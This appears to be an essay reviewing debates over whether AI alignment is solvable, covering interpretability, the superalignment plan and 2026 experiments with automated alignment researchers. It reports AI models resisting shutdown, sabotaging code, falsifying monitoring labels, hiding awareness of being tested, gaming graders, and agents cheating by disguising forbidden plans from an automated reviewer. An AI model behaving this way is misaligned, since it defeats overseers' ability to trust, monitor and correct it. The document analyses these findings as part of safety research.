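These results count against the claim that companies have no ability to make an AI respect guardrails. They don't show that a superintelligence would still respect them, and the researchers themselves call aligning one an unsolved problem. The researchers also don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so training had not fully established the character. The researchers have a good recipe and a partial explanation of why it works,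 which is still alchemy in Rahimi's sense, though a careful kind.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from the summer of 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

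*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), first written for Anthropic's staff, calls most current models "pretty well aligned", but evhub is still very worried about future ones, as are Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay even leans slightly towards Claude 3 Opus over a median human when considering whose values would be better to follow after full reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect training to produce something very different from any human goal.

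### Reading AI minds

If training can't guarantee an AI's goals, perhaps people could look inside and check them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers had a real chance of building an "MRI for AI". His colleagues had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, that corresponds to a concept. They had also traced some chains of reasoning. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

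Amodei wanted to scan a model for signs of deception or power-seeking, treat it with more training, and scan it again, as a doctor might. He thought the method would probably be reliable within five to ten years, but feared that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

Yudkowsky and Soares like interpretability research, and once told a large foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way to do so. But in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have fully explained what every number in it meant. Nobody can do that for even a small part of a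 language model. Yet in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. LeCun signed the statement, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it wasn't true.

In the book, they add that learning to read an AI's mind isn't a plan for aligning it, just as learning what happens inside atoms isn't a plan for building a reactor that won't melt down. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has built a safe reactor without first learning about atoms. It also overlooks Amodei's proposal, which uses scans only to diagnose problems and training to fix them.

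Researchers who find a fault in a model can occasionally fix it. In 2024 many language models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, gathered statistics on what made each position in the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, respond most strongly, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

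Yudkowsky applauded, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The case also differs from alignment because everyone already knew the right answer. Researchers who suppress something that looks like deception may not be able to tell whether the model has become honest or just stopped showing the sign they were looking for.

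Repairs of this kind can mislead the people who make them. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it gave directions for travelling there by train. Later work showed that the edit had left the old fact in place and added a stronger one that overrode it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model's answer was Rome.

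Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people may see a warning and not know what to do about it, as happened with the strain gauges on OceanGate's submersible. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI executives to OceanGate's founder, who kept saying he was measuring the problem. Nanda's team has handled at least one warning better. Palisade Research had found models resisting shutdown so that they could finish a set of maths problems. One of Nanda's colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that it focused on the unfinished problems, with no sign of a desire to survive for its own sake. He then changed the instructions to test this explanation. When he told the models that another AI would finish the work, or that allowing the shutdown mattered more, their resistance fell to zero.

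That is a proper diagnosis, and it required no advanced tools. But it depended on the models writing out reasoning that people could read, and Lindsey says this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

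Nanda no longer expects anyone to understand a whole model in time. He told Wiblin that interpretability had gone from a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of being a medium one. Some of the best interpretability tools are simple. A linear probe, which checks a model's activations for a direction associated with a concept, identified harmful requests with 99.9 per cent accuracy, even when a user had tricked the model into complying. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chose problems where it could test its progress on existing models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term programme of full understanding, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within eighteen months.

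The new methods are nonetheless better than anything Amodei had in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the activation's information. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but they are readable and become more informative as training goes on. The researchers also checked their main findings by other methods.

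Anthropic used this in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned about this problem, since an AI that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. This reading is more useful than those from OceanGate's strain gauges, because the auditors know what it means and can give the test result less weight. Anthropic now also uses interpretability after real incidents to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Yudkowsky and Soares had said experts could not do.

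None of this provides the guarantee they want. Nanda agrees, and says no other method will provide one either. He recommends layering several imperfect safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each covers some of the others' holes. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous plan in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous plan in a thousand will get past all three. But an AI that knew what each safeguard could detect could search for a plan that all three would miss, and the calculation would no longer apply.

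## The plan to have AI solve alignment

Developers train AI partly by having people judge its answers, but OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people won't be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. It therefore proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

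Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead a new team. It would use AI to help people evaluate other AIs, search automatically for bad behaviour, and train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The test of success was demanding, since the team had to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

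The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got anything close to the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). One said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of four years or 5 per cent a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This doesn't show that the plan was bad, because OpenAI never really tried it.

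Leike took the idea to Anthropic. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he wanted a model as good at alignment research as his own team, and one that the team could trust to do it. He did not consider it his job to align superintelligence directly. By then Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts the team collected from tests.

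Both companies also expect to automate AI research in general. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts an AI research "intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60 per cent chance that AI research and development will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. If they are right, AI will soon speed up the work that makes AI more capable, and human alignment researchers will struggle to keep up without similar help.

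### A dilemma and a second argument

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two versions of the plan. In weak superalignment, AI only helps people understand other AIs. They accept that a fairly unintelligent AI could do this, but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. In strong superalignment, AI does the alignment research itself. They write, in a passage that Kraus quotes, that an AI able to do this "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy".

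Against the strong version, they argue that any AI able to solve alignment would be dangerous unless someone had already aligned it, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. An AI too weak to be dangerous would, in their view, also be too weak to solve alignment. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they explain that they think a real solution would require understanding far more about intelligence and how to craft it, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. They expect any AI that could complete that work to be capable of strategy and deception.

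Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Developers could keep rejecting an AI's proposals until they got one with no visible flaw, but it might still have a flaw they couldn't find because the plan was too complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the field can tell good plans from bad ones even now, when humans write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and there are years to think them over.

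They also don't expect companies to respond well to a warning. They imagine a young AI that hasn't yet thought of hiding anything and regularly tells its operators that it will betray them when it matures. The company blames "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and trains the AI to stop saying so.

The two arguments depend on each other more than they may seem to. If people could reliably check alignment research, they wouldn't need to trust the AI that produced it, and the dilemma would be much weaker.

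### Useful before dangerous

Kraus doubts that the dilemma covers every case. He finds it hard to rule out near-future AI that is clever enough to produce useful insights and aligned enough to "consistently avoid murdering people". He concedes that AI may not make large, trustworthy contributions until it is highly intelligent and dangerous. But developers could have cheap language models check the memory, outputs and emails of an AI doing research for signs of malice.

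The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect usefulness to come first. He thinks any AI capable of taking control from people would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. A rogue AI that wanted its successors to share its goals would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. So somebody will probably have an AI that could do the research for some period before a takeover. Carlsmith also argues that such a researcher can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. They would then have a lot of fast, expert help.

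This shows that the ability will probably exist in time, but not that anyone will get honest work out of it. Carlsmith himself worries about AIs that sabotage their research or hold back their best ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that matching the best human experts isn't enough, since those experts have made almost no progress. They seem to believe this, because in the book they put some of their hope in engineering people who are better than the greatest scientists at finding new ideas. Carlsmith would answer that many fast copies of a good researcher could do decades of work in a short time. Whether that is enough depends on whether alignment needs a lot of ordinary good research or a few insights that no living person could have, and neither side can settle this by argument.

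The reviewer who compared AI safety to training a loyal army objects to the other half of the dilemma, the claim that nobody could trust a capable AI. The reviewer argues that we trust people in some situations but not others, and could do the same with AIs. The book divides intelligence into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (making things happen). The reviewer would like developers to build AIs that are far better than people at weighing large amounts of evidence but weak at steering, and use them to predict the results of each alignment strategy.

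Using a pure predictor is a reasonable way out of the dilemma, because it would have much less reason to deceive anyone. But a predictor can help choose among plans only if one of them is good. The reviewer puts the chance that people already have the ideas they need at about 75 per cent, and that estimate covers only moderately superhuman AI. An earlier MIRI paper also argues that the necessary tasks require an AI to pursue goals quite capably, which is enough for a catastrophe if the goals are wrong. The reviewer finds that argument coherent but has very different intuitions about what the tasks are. Meanwhile, companies are building research agents that steer towards a goal for days at a time.

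Leike's simpler reason for trust is that people will be able to read and understand a human-level alignment researcher's work, because it is their own subject. He was also encouraged by automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on them than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still. But he called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could understand the models' outputs, and said that aligning models whose outputs people can't understand was unsolved.

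Some of the optimism looks premature after the misconduct of 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly intelligent, very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, and often poor at working out what its user wanted. He calls this a "nightmare combination" at a time when companies are automating AI research. Such a model could be a bad alignment researcher without plotting anything, just by producing whatever results its graders would rate highly.

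### What automated researchers have done

The first of Anthropic's two experiments was about how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem the superalignment team had worked on. The weak model stands in for people and the strong model for a superintelligence. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents proposed ideas, tested them and tried again. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between weak supervision and training on the correct answers, with 1 meaning all of it. According to Anthropic, nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, and beat a baseline that human researchers had tuned.

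A commenter on Leike's essay doubted that this score captures the hard part of the problem. The doubt seems justified, because computing the score requires the correct answers, and nobody will have them when the strong model knows more than any person.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical job of reducing known faults in small open models. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and started again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using any test data.

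On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the test scores for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on even a single test scored zero for that fault. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

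The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved behaviour in open-ended audits. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the humans.

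The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so making that many attempts is affordable. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

This counts against the first half of the dilemma in its broadest form, because AI that can't take over the world has already done useful alignment research. It is weaker evidence against the version that Yudkowsky and Soares care about, since reducing known, measurable faults is a long way from aligning a superintelligence. The agents also weren't very inventive. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques. Both times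 they were following the published literature. If an immature field's plans fail together, hundreds of variations on its most popular methods don't offer much protection.

In the same experiment, a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed each case of cheating, and the researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

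In a smaller trial, a weaker AI helped to align a stronger one, which is closer to what the superalignment plan needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In Sonnet's best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. This was one successful step of the kind Kraus and Leike have in mind, but it was a small one, and Sonnet could check its progress against the audit throughout.

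### Judging research without a score

Much alignment research has no such audit. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument. An experiment published in August 2026 gives some support to each side's worries but little to Leike's claim.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the same pair initially agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which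 the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the expert label in 77 per cent of these fairly clear cases.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60 per cent, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a laboratory picks one of eight proposals by a knockout tournament, so the best proposal must win three comparisons. If the judge's errors are independent, a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time will pick the best proposal about 46 per cent of the time (0.77³). A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will pick it about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice. These figures are only illustrative. Real proposals are often harder to tell apart than the benchmark's pairs, and an AI that wanted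 to mislead its judges would make sure that their errors weren't independent.

The calculation also counts agreement with experts as accuracy, but experts can agree and be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Alchemists might have agreed 77 per cent of the time about which recipe for gold looked most promising, even though none of the recipes worked. The models' low score is evidence that they can't yet replace human judgment, but the initial disagreement among the experts suggests that human judgment isn't very reliable either. That disagreement supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, though the experts were judging proposals, and people may be better at judging finished research.

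Models do far better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

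Leike suggests that if models have poor taste, they could try many things, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. In the tournament, the laboratory would test all eight proposals instead of guessing which is best. This works wherever a test can identify the best proposal, but such tests are easier to find in research that makes AI more capable than in alignment research. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

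Carlsmith would start by automating a huge amount of the alignment research that people can verify by experiment or formal proof. Some of that work would go into better ways to detect scheming and to use AI to help people evaluate other AIs. People would then use these tools on conceptual research, where at present the only way to check an argument is to think about it. This plan is the best reply to the second argument, because it doesn't require people to recognise a finished solution unaided.

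A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual judgment, for instance when a researcher asks whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Another researcher made a similar objection to Leike, arguing that every stage of a project involves small judgments, and that human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because different groups make different ones, while copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Leike replied that people would keep checking the important results for some time and that most of the small judgments don't matter much. But he agreed that getting models to do better at tasks without a clear measure of success was among the plan's biggest weak points, and that his team hadn't made much progress on it.

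In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research and build the safety case for each new generation of AI, meaning the evidence and argument that it is safe. They argue that the plan could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if none of the agents is scheming, because the agents could make honest mistakes that the people checking their work couldn't see. Carlsmith's experiments would reduce this danger, but the no-retry condition limits how much, because people can experiment only on AIs whose failures they would survive.

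Carlsmith also warns that the plan could fail for lack of time, money or computing power, and admits he has no clever answer to this. He thinks it remains extremely important to hold back the development of more capable AI while the work is done. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he thinks international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. That would take much more commitment than OpenAI showed to its superalignment team.
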